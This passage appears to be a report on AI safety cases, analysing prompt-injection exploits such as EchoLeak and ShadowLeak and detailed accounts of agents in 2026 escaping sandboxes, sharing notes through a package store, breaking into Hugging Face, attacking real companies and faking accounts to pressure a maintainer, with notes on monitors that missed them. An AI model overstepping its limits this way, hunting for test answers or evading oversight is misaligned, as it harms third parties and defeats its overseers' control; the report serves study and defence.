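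Gemma-7B seemed to be an exception because it gave slightly fewer unsafe answers when it had safe documents. But it was also bad at using documents. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, often because it failed to detect those answers. A version that was better at using documents might have been less safe.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes more cleanly. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 987 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, then tested five small open models on a subset of 346 that covered the types of harm more evenly. The models received either no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless documents.

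Every model gave its most harmful answers when the documents contained the information requested. The models were safest with random documents, so longer input alone did not cause the problem. When the documents covered the topic but lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as with no documents, or safer, and a fourth was slightly worse. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became much more harmful. In one case, it refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents, but when given documents on the topic, it wrote that they did not contain the information and then supplied some anyway.

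The newer result narrows the Bloomberg finding. Safe documents can make a model less safe, but how much depends on the model, and a document that contains the answer is a larger danger. The results may differ partly because the teams defined "safe" differently. A passage about GPS trackers is harmless until somebody asks how to avoid the police, so nobody can certify a document as safe without knowing what users will ask. Neither team tested the large commercial models of 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided all commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms.

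For a safety case, developers have to repeat their safety tests with retrieval switched on, using the documents that the product will search. A model's refusal to answer dangerous questions in an ordinary chat is weak evidence that it will refuse them when its prompt also contains five retrieved paragraphs.

### Oracles and tools

The second claim, that the system can only answer, is much older than these products. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed it in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a philosophy paper about machines far more intelligent than people. They defined an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

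One of their reasons is that answers change the world through the people who read them. An oracle with aims of its own could choose its words to persuade its keepers to let it out, or recommend a plan with consequences they failed to see. The three philosophers thought that precautions such as physically isolating the machine and resetting it between questions could each help, but that none was sufficient.

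In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more optimistic argument in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI. He distinguished tools from agents. Both work out which action would best achieve some goal, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows the user the action, the reasons for it and the alternatives. Google Maps is a tool because it plans a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought that a very capable AI could work in the same way, and that those concerned about AI risk had neglected this possibility.

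The writer Gwern Branwen replied to this line of thought in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that tools will lose out to agents even if they are safe. Having a person read and approve every suggestion is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its system act directly will beat one that does not. Agents should also become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look up, what to compute and what to try next can learn more than one that has to work with whatever it receives.

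These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Karnofsky's distinction applies to a particular product at a particular time, and an engineer can check it by looking for the step that carries out the action. Gwern's argument implies that somebody will soon add that step. Recent products fit this prediction fairly well. ChatGPT's Deep Research, for instance, answers questions, but to do so it browses the web and chooses which pages to open.

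The tool design also depends on the user making a real decision about each answer, and on the display of an answer not itself causing anything to happen. The first assumption can fail without any scheming by the machine, as it did in the Sixth Circuit case, where a busy lawyer didn't check. The second assumption failed in Microsoft's Copilot.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a company's emails, files and other internal material. In 2025 the security company Aim Security found a flaw in it, which it named EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email that caused Copilot to gather other internal information and pass it to a server the outsider controlled, without the employee clicking on anything. The flaw showed that such an assistant can leak information even if only employees who already have access to the material see its answers. *EchoLeak* (2025), a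 paper about the flaw, describes it in its title as the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system.

Two limits on Copilot failed together. It treated text in an email as an instruction, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, and its output could trigger a request to an outside server. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the flaw as a combination of an outsider's email, access to the company's content, a model that followed instructions in the text it retrieved, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have blocked the attack.

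The first failure arises partly because retrieval-augmented generation gives the model the developer's instruction, the retrieved passages and the user's question as one stretch of text. Developers can mark the passages as material to read, not obey, and train models to respect the marks. But both measures rely on the model's behavior, as does the instruction to use only the documents. Anyone who can get text into the collection can try to influence the answers. If the collection includes incoming email, outsiders can do this by sending a message.

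Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the United States' National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its service and said it knew of no case in which anyone had used it against customers. The evidence therefore comes from a controlled demonstration rather than a real theft, but it is enough to refute the claim that such an assistant could not send data out.

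A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. Text hidden in an email could lead the system to look up private information in the inbox and send it to an outside website. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Here too there was no sign of attacks on the public. The product had permission only to read email and browse, but opening a web page means sending a request to an outside server, and that request can carry information. A "read-only" system usually cannot change anything, but it may still be able to send information out.

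Other software may also act on an answer. Suppose a shop uses an assistant to read complaints and write "yes" or "no" in a box marked "refund", and a payments program pays every customer with a "yes". The assistant only answers and has no access to the shop's bank account, yet a customer might be able to get money from the shop by including instructions to the assistant in a complaint. In Karnofsky's terms, the shop has built an agent out of a tool and a payments program, perhaps without anyone noticing.

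### Checking the claim that every answer comes from the documents

To support the first claim, a developer has to show that each sentence of an answer is backed by a cited passage. Part of this work is easy to automate. A program can confirm that every cited document exists and that every quotation appears in it word for word. This check would have caught the invented quotations in the Sixth Circuit case before anyone filed them.

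It would not have caught the misrepresented holdings, because deciding whether a passage supports a sentence takes judgment. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal authority must also fit the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. Experts sometimes disagree. When a fourth reviewer regraded 48 of the answers in the study by Magesh and colleagues, the new grade matched the original 85.4% of the time.

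AI systems can do some of this checking, but published results are mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) put errors into the citations in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, run as an agent that could look things up, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its alarms were false. Newer models may well do better, but a developer would have to measure that on its own documents.

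Long answers make the standard harder to meet. If each sentence independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a 15-sentence answer has about a 74% chance of being supported throughout. In the 2024 study, Westlaw's tool hallucinated more often than the other two legal products and also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words. A developer can improve the odds by keeping answers short and deleting any sentence that fails the check.

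A system that removes a citation should also delete the sentence that relied on it. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case, and they suspected that the software was removing citations to bad law but leaving the text. The sentences most in need of checking are then the hardest to check, because they have no citation to follow.

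The system should also report when the documents do not contain an answer. To check this, testers can take questions it answers correctly, remove the relevant documents and ask again. Any substantive answer is then a failure. Testers need to read the whole reply, because a model can report that the documents lack an answer and then give one from memory, as Qwen did.

Demir ran a version of this test in which models had to choose which of several holdings a court had cited a case for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six language models that generate text picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. They were mostly small, cheap models using little reasoning, so the strongest models might do better. The test was also multiple-choice and did not involve a search.

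The most cautious system Demir tested was Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items with no correct option. But it also answered "none of these" in 26.2% of the items that had a correct option, compared with less than 8% for every text-generating model. Developers need to report both rates, because a system that always refuses would pass the test with the documents removed but be useless.

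Using two models may be better than relying on one. When Demir accepted the best text-generating model's answer only if a decision model such as Jev agreed with it, wrong citations fell by half. A person would review the other answers, which takes time, but a false citation in a court filing would probably be worse.

### Mapping what consumes the output

The second claim needs different evidence, because reading the answers will not reveal what happens to them afterwards. The developer has to list everything that receives the system's output and record what each recipient does automatically. For the shop's assistant, the recipients include the employee who reads the summaries of complaints, the screen that displays them, the database that stores them and the payments program that reads the refund box. A screen that loads images or previews links, rather than showing only plain text, may contact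 outside servers before the employee reads anything.

The map also has to show who can add text to the documents, which for an email assistant means anyone who knows the address. The developer has to break every path from an untrusted writer to an automatic action. The shop could have an employee approve each refund, and Copilot's screen could load content only from approved addresses. Isolating the system from outside networks would close more paths, but an isolated system can still mislead the person who reads its answers.

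An employee who approves refunds is a barrier only if they sometimes say no. The shop can test this by mixing some plainly unjustified refunds into the queue and counting how many the employee approves. If the employee approves them all, the assistant is in effect making the payments.

Testers can check the technical paths similarly, by putting a harmless instruction in a document, such as a request to visit a web page they own, and then asking the assistant ordinary questions about that document. A visit to the page reveals a way out that is missing from the map. Testers also need the right logs. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own network and its employees' browsers could have seen nothing unusual. Such a customer depends on the vendor to record these requests and share the records.

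## Sandboxed systems and the incidents of 2026

An AI agent carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other programs, so a developer cannot make it safe by restricting it to answering questions. Many developers instead run it in a sandbox and argue that it cannot reach anything it could damage. In 2026 this argument failed at two leading AI companies. OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox. At Anthropic, an internet connection that everyone believed was closed was open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out.

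### The parts of a sandbox

A sandbox usually consists of several barriers around a process, which is a running program. A process depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files or send data. The kernel can block these actions, and it can also hide the computer's other files and programs from the process. Linux, the operating system on most servers, hides them with a feature called namespaces.

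A container is a group of processes that the kernel isolates in this way, together with the files they need. Containers use few resources and start quickly, so a company can give every test run a fresh one. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, and a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. Google's gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second, more limited kernel between the container and the machine's own.

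A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including a separate kernel. A program that takes over this kernel controls only the imitation, and to escape it still has to find a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. Virtual machines use more memory than containers and start more slowly, which matters to a company running thousands of tests at once.

A sandbox separates a program from the machine it runs on. Network rules control which other machines the program can contact, and credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, determine what it can do on them. An agent that holds an administrator's password can wreck a database over a permitted connection without escaping the sandbox.

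OpenAI's research sandboxes combined most of these parts, according to its technical report on the 2026 incident. Each test run had its own container with no direct connection to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. Many containers shared the same Artifactory credential. Some could also read web pages through a cache that OpenAI controlled.

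### Why a sandbox weakens as models improve

Anyone who says that an agent cannot escape its sandbox assumes that the boundary exists as described, that it has no flaw the agent can find and exploit, and that it covers every service the agent shares with other systems. A tester can check whether the boundary exists by trying a forbidden connection from inside, and can check the shared services by listing everything the agent can contact and everything those services can contact in turn.

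No inspection can show that a sandbox has no usable flaws, because large programs nearly always contain flaws that nobody has found yet. Security specialists call a flaw unknown to the software's maker a zero-day. The sandbox argument therefore depends on an inability claim, namely that this particular agent is not skilled enough to find the flaws that exist.

Suppose a skilled attacker would need two months to find the easiest hidden flaw in a sandbox. The sandbox will contain an agent that can do only an afternoon's worth of such work, but not a later agent that can do two months' worth.

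The risk of an escape also grows with the number of attempts. If each run has probability p of finding a way out, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of N runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in 10,000, that chance is about 63% after 10,000 runs and over 99% after 50,000. The risk is worse if the agents can pass information to one another, because all of them can then use what one discovers.

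The possible damage is also growing. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that by May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic also observed that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. It had seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task.

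### Testing whether a model can get out and whether it will

The direct way to test a sandbox is to have a model try to escape it. In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which focuses on containers, as the first benchmark to systematically measure whether agents can break out. AISI built it because evaluators use sandboxes to observe dangerous abilities safely, and a sufficiently skilled agent could use those abilities against the sandbox.

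If a model escapes from one kind of container in a benchmark, the developer should stop relying on that kind. Even if the model does not escape, the developer's own sandbox may have flaws that the benchmark doesn't include. A container benchmark also provides little evidence about the package stores and other shared services around a real sandbox.

Anthropic's Siren, published in November 2026, tests what a model does when it can leave its sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help finish the task. This bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. There are 26 weakened environments, built from namespaces, Docker containers, gVisor containers and virtual machines, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic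 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). They yield more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency or encourage the model to search, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or give it permission to use what is outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one so that nothing real is at risk.

Siren records separately whether an agent reached outside its sandbox, whether it used what it found there, and whether its behavior was misaligned. For example, an agent that has to repair a failing program reaches outside if it opens a folder beyond its sandbox. If it finds a password there and logs in with it, it has also used what it found. Anthropic counts this as misaligned only if the agent had no reasonable grounds for believing that it had permission.

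The results differ greatly between these measures. Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected partners, used outside resources without a reasonable belief in permission in 25.8% of cases. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) puts the rate for the latest models at 0.6% to 1.6%. But 杨 reports that those same models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

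A developer who relies on the sandbox should care most about the larger figure, because the sandbox is supposed to stop models from reaching outside. Anthropic built these sandboxes to leak, so the figure is not an escape rate for ordinary ones. The smaller figure is evidence about how the models behave once they are out, so in a safety case it would support a trustworthiness argument, not a control argument.

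As one simple remedy, Anthropic also described the sandbox in the model's instructions, stated its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access. This cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. Anthropic then combined these instructions with a tool for reporting flaws and with auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. Misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

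The scores of zero are encouraging, but if each of the 1,700 scenarios counts as one independent trial, a zero is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about one in 570. The rate in everyday work may be far lower, because the scenarios were deliberately tempting, or higher, if some models suspected a test and behaved better than usual. Anthropic warned that the results are not probabilities of harm in real use and that the remedies do not replace configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its flaws.

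### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full capabilities, so safety depended heavily on the sandbox.

The trouble had started that spring, during training. Artifactory could store files as well as supply them, and on 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note there asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began to leave their own. Each agent had its own container, but they could now exchange information using a shared credential that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a software flaw. By 26 May some agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

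OpenAI had several chances to notice.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt it with some fixes, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
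| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity connected with Artifactory | OpenAI stopped the tests and on 20 July connected them with the break-in at Hugging Face |

The fixes of early July worked for about a day. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached an outside website through Artifactory again. The next day an agent took control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network rules blocked the agent until it bypassed them through another flaw in Artifactory.

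The agents then looked for the answers to their test. They inferred that these might be on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers. Hugging Face cut off the access on 13 July. Its records contain about 17,600 actions, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

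Hugging Face ended the break-in a week before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. When Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI identified its models as the source nine days after the first entry into Hugging Face and 55 days after the first internet access through Artifactory.

Impossible tasks seem to have been part of the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could not solve its task kept searching, and the longer it worked, the more likely it was to start probing the sandbox. A developer who judges a sandbox's strength from runs in which the agent finishes quickly will therefore overestimate it.

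OpenAI responded by removing Artifactory from its research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network isolation, and uses its own models to search for weaknesses. It also expanded automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the run.

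According to OpenAI, the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system with hindsight, so this is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch something new. In June, staff also received an alert but let the run continue.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. That period excludes the warnings of May and June and the discovery on 19 July, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of why nobody stopped the agents earlier.

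### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. Within a day it had found three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. The earliest dated from April, so the incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

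The models had been playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional organisation's computers to find a hidden piece of data. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but without either company knowing, the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between them.

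No model had to exploit a flaw to leave its sandbox. One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after identifying the company as real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its account, and neither had noticed the activity.

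An attempt to open an ordinary web page from inside each environment would have exposed the mistake before the tests started. Watching the tests would have been far less reliable. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and at that rate someone who watched 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong. (The rate is only an average, since the runs differed in their tasks and connections.)

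While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that its first large review had left out a set of runs that also had internet access. These runs included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

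Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they saw were simulated. In September it withdrew much of this defence, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

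Closing the connection and correcting the instructions would have solved the problem if a false belief had been its only cause. But a reckless model may still do damage in another environment whose boundary has a different flaw. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

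Monitoring had a related weakness. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen did well, but one that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. To address this, it paused its cybersecurity tests and added a program that blocks attempts to probe or leave the environment and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to checking the environment's isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution and have the model try to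 escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox.

Testers should also write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about what the model cannot do. If the claim is false, it gives the model no guidance on what to do with a connection it finds, and it may even encourage the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

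### An open connection at the UK institute

AISI also had an incident in July 2026, but it had never claimed that the models were isolated. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards to see what they could do. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one exercise across several models. The Record reported that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

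Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI was relying on the models to stay within the exercise, which is an assumption about their behavior, so the incident was a failure of trust in the models and not of a capability-limit argument. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's August report, in which the institute conceded that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behavior.

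AISI later recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results. These findings make it hard to dismiss the incident as peculiar to one test or one model.

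AISI no longer allows open internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute is adding real-time monitoring and more precise network controls, and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior. The new monitoring and controls are in effect the start of a sandbox, which the original test lacked.

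### Ordinary security failure or a limit of isolation

Some security specialists see nothing fundamentally new in these events. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the OpenAI incident was more about containment than about an attacker, and that the basic security practices of the past three decades still determine the outcome. McKerchar drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure.

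A lot of evidence supports this view. Anthropic and its partner did not check that a connection meant to be closed was closed. OpenAI gave many sandboxes one credential, connected them all to one service, and did not stop a run that had set off an alarm. These were mistakes by the standards of any security textbook, and would have been even if the program in the sandbox had been an ordinary virus.

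In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) also criticises OpenAI's security, faulting the company for ignoring what its staff saw in May and for rebuilding Artifactory without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a recently published flaw of this kind to take control of a machine on OpenAI's network, so at least that part of the incident required no unknown weakness.

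Green thinks the known incidents may be only a small part of the problem, since outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites. He also notes that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent was caught contacting an outside chatbot. This was about a month after the company published its repair plan. The episode shows how hard it is to find every way out of a large research network. It does not show that the repairs fail, since some were still in progress.

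The incidents at the two companies also support different conclusions. Better routine checks would very probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic, which believes they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* calls Anthropic's failure different from OpenAI's, though not reassuring. At OpenAI, good practice would have reduced the damage and shortened the incident, but some of the flaws were unknown even to JFrog, so nobody could have put them on a checklist.

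Sandboxes have always had unknown flaws, but these agents searched for weaknesses while they ran, tried again when they failed and passed on what they learned. A virus, by contrast, mostly carries out a plan its author made beforehand. A company that judged its sandbox adequate for ordinary software could not assume it was adequate for these agents. Isolation problems have continued on a smaller scale. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated low in severity.

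OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and it recommends several independent ones. If each of two barriers has a one-in-100 chance of failing during a test, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. But if both depend on the same package store, a single flaw there may defeat them together, and the chance that both fail may be close to one in 100. The network rules that stopped an agent on 9 July acted as a second barrier until Artifactory provided a way around them.

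Better-behaved models could serve as another layer, but AISI and Anthropic differ in emphasis. AISI (2026) insists that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Anthropic also wants secure environments, but says Claude should behave properly when the other layers fail. A developer can consistently want both secure environments and well-behaved models, but neither is yet reliable enough to justify weakness in the other.

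The barriers also have to leave the agent able to work. Some of OpenAI's tasks required software packages or web pages, so it allowed the connections as a compromise between security and usefulness rather than isolating its containers completely. The safety case needs to defend each such connection separately. A copy of the necessary packages inside each sandbox is easier to defend than a live service that hundreds of agents share, because an agent cannot use the copy to store anything for others.

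A barrier may still fail, so the safety case also has to cover how quickly someone would notice and stop the agent. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. An alarm within 30 minutes would leave time to intervene, if the person who receives it is authorized to stop the run and does so.

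## Using capability tests to show that a model is too weak

A sandbox works only if the model inside lacks the skill to get out. An inability argument makes the stronger claim that a model would be too weak to do serious harm even without a sandbox. Occasionally a model's design is enough to show that it lacks an ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose architecture cannot process audio. But a model's design cannot show that it is unable to break into a power station's computers, so developers rely on tests.

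In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI set out how a developer could write such an argument about cyberattacks. Their template is a tree with a broad safety claim at the top and test results at the bottom. Each claim depends on the narrower ones beneath it and on an assumption that connects them. The template also lists eight possible objections, called defeaters, that a real safety case would have to answer.

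### From cyber risk to a particular attack

The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave it to others to decide what is unacceptable. They state the limit in words because they think nobody can yet reliably convert test results into a numerical level of risk. The claim is one branch of a complete safety case, which would have other branches for biological weapons and loss of control. The complete case holds only if the branches cover every major kind of risk, and both the risk in each branch and the total risk are acceptable.

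The template next divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which resemble nothing seen before. By definition, these two categories cover every attack. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer watches for novel attacks after release, revises the safety case if one appears, and takes the model offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge two defeaters. Harm could occur before monitoring detects it, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

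Only the branch for conventional attacks can be an inability argument as Clymer and colleagues define it, because the branch for novel attacks relies on the developer's power to switch off a model that may turn out to be dangerous.

That branch splits into threat models, each of which combines an actor, a method and a target. Actors range from a novice with no technical training to a state that spends up to a billion dollars on one operation, and targets from hardened national infrastructure to "soft" targets. In the worked example, a person with some technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

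The developer can test only the easiest combinations, on the assumption that a model too weak to help with the easiest harmful attacks is also too weak to help with harder ones. This works only if the developer has correctly identified the easiest attacks. The worked example, an attack on a power station, can't be one of them, since most small businesses are easier to break into. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the developer may not know of some attack methods because they are secret for national security reasons. They suggest working with government cybersecurity agencies, which may know of them.

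### From the attack to a test score

Testers cannot have a model attack a real power station, so the template uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks. Anthropic's models were doing exercises of this kind when they attacked real companies. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The exercises are easy to grade because the model either finds the hidden data or doesn't.

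Each set of tasks has a threshold, the score an apprentice would get. The argument requires that the tasks be good indicators of skill against real infrastructure, and that the threshold mark the point at which the model becomes useful to the data analyst. Goemans and colleagues would ideally set the threshold by experiment, with analysts and apprentices attempting the tasks using only internet search. They acknowledge that volunteers may lack a real attacker's motives and constraints. They also list two ways the argument could fail. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on, and a combined score may hide what the model can do when it uses several abilities together.

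The developer must then choose test settings that cover every realistic way the actor might use the model. The model can work alone or with an evaluator who gives hints and fixes its tools, or people can attempt the tasks with the model's help in a controlled experiment. These settings correspond to different routes to harm. For instance, an experiment in which novices chat with the model will not show what it could do inside a scaffold built by a skilled programmer.

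The bottom level of the argument is a test result, such as a score no higher than the apprentices' on the flaw-finding tasks. The result supports the claims above it only if the testers made no serious errors and got the model to perform at its best. The last three defeaters are reasons to doubt that it performed at its best: outsiders may have better techniques than the testers, they may have better training data, and the model might sandbag.

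A model can also pass the test and still make attacks more common. The template counts uplift only when the model raises someone to a higher tier of attacker, so helping a professional work twice as fast does not count. Goemans and colleagues say that later versions should account for larger and more frequent attacks.

### Four steps to a probability

Balesni and colleagues describe the reasoning behind most tests of dangerous capabilities as a procedure with four steps:

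1. Draw a graph of the relevant capabilities, with arrows showing which depend on which.
2. Design tasks that measure each capability.
3. Run the tasks, and turn the results into a probability that the model can do each one.
4. Combine these into an overall probability that the model has the capability at the top of the graph.

Developers rarely do all of this explicitly. They usually don't draw a graph or assign probabilities, so readers of a test report have to guess how the developers got from the scores to the conclusion.

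The last step is harder than it looks because the abilities an attack requires may be related, and the attacker may already have some of them. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw and then exploiting it, and testers think there is a 20% chance that the model can do the first and a 30% chance that it can do the second. If these are independent, the chance that it can do both is 6%. But the same knowledge of software helps with both, so the true figure could be as high as 20%. An attacker who already knows how to exploit flaws needs help only with finding them, so the figure for that attacker is 20% whether or not the two abilities are related.

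These probabilities also differ from success rates. A model that succeeds only once in 200 attempts can do the task, so a low average score does not show that a model is unable to do it unless the developer also says how many attempts an attacker could make.

### Failing the proxy and failing the real task

The argument depends largely on the inference that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one. This inference is well supported when the proxy is a simplified piece of the real task. A model that can't find a flaw planted in a short program is unlikely to find an unknown one in the software of an electricity grid, where there is far more code and people are on guard. Clymer and colleagues recommend demonstrating a margin of safety by also testing easier versions of the task and its component steps. If the model fails those too, the conclusion holds even if the proxy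 is a fairly poor imitation of a real attack.

One objection to relying on a proxy task is that it can be harder than the real one. A hacking exercise gives the model a fixed target, but a real attacker can give up on a well-defended company and try one that runs old software. The attacker may also know something about the target that the model does not. Balesni and colleagues note that ability or inability on one task often does not transfer straightforwardly to related tasks. They expect the gap between tests and real use to grow as models take on more complex work.

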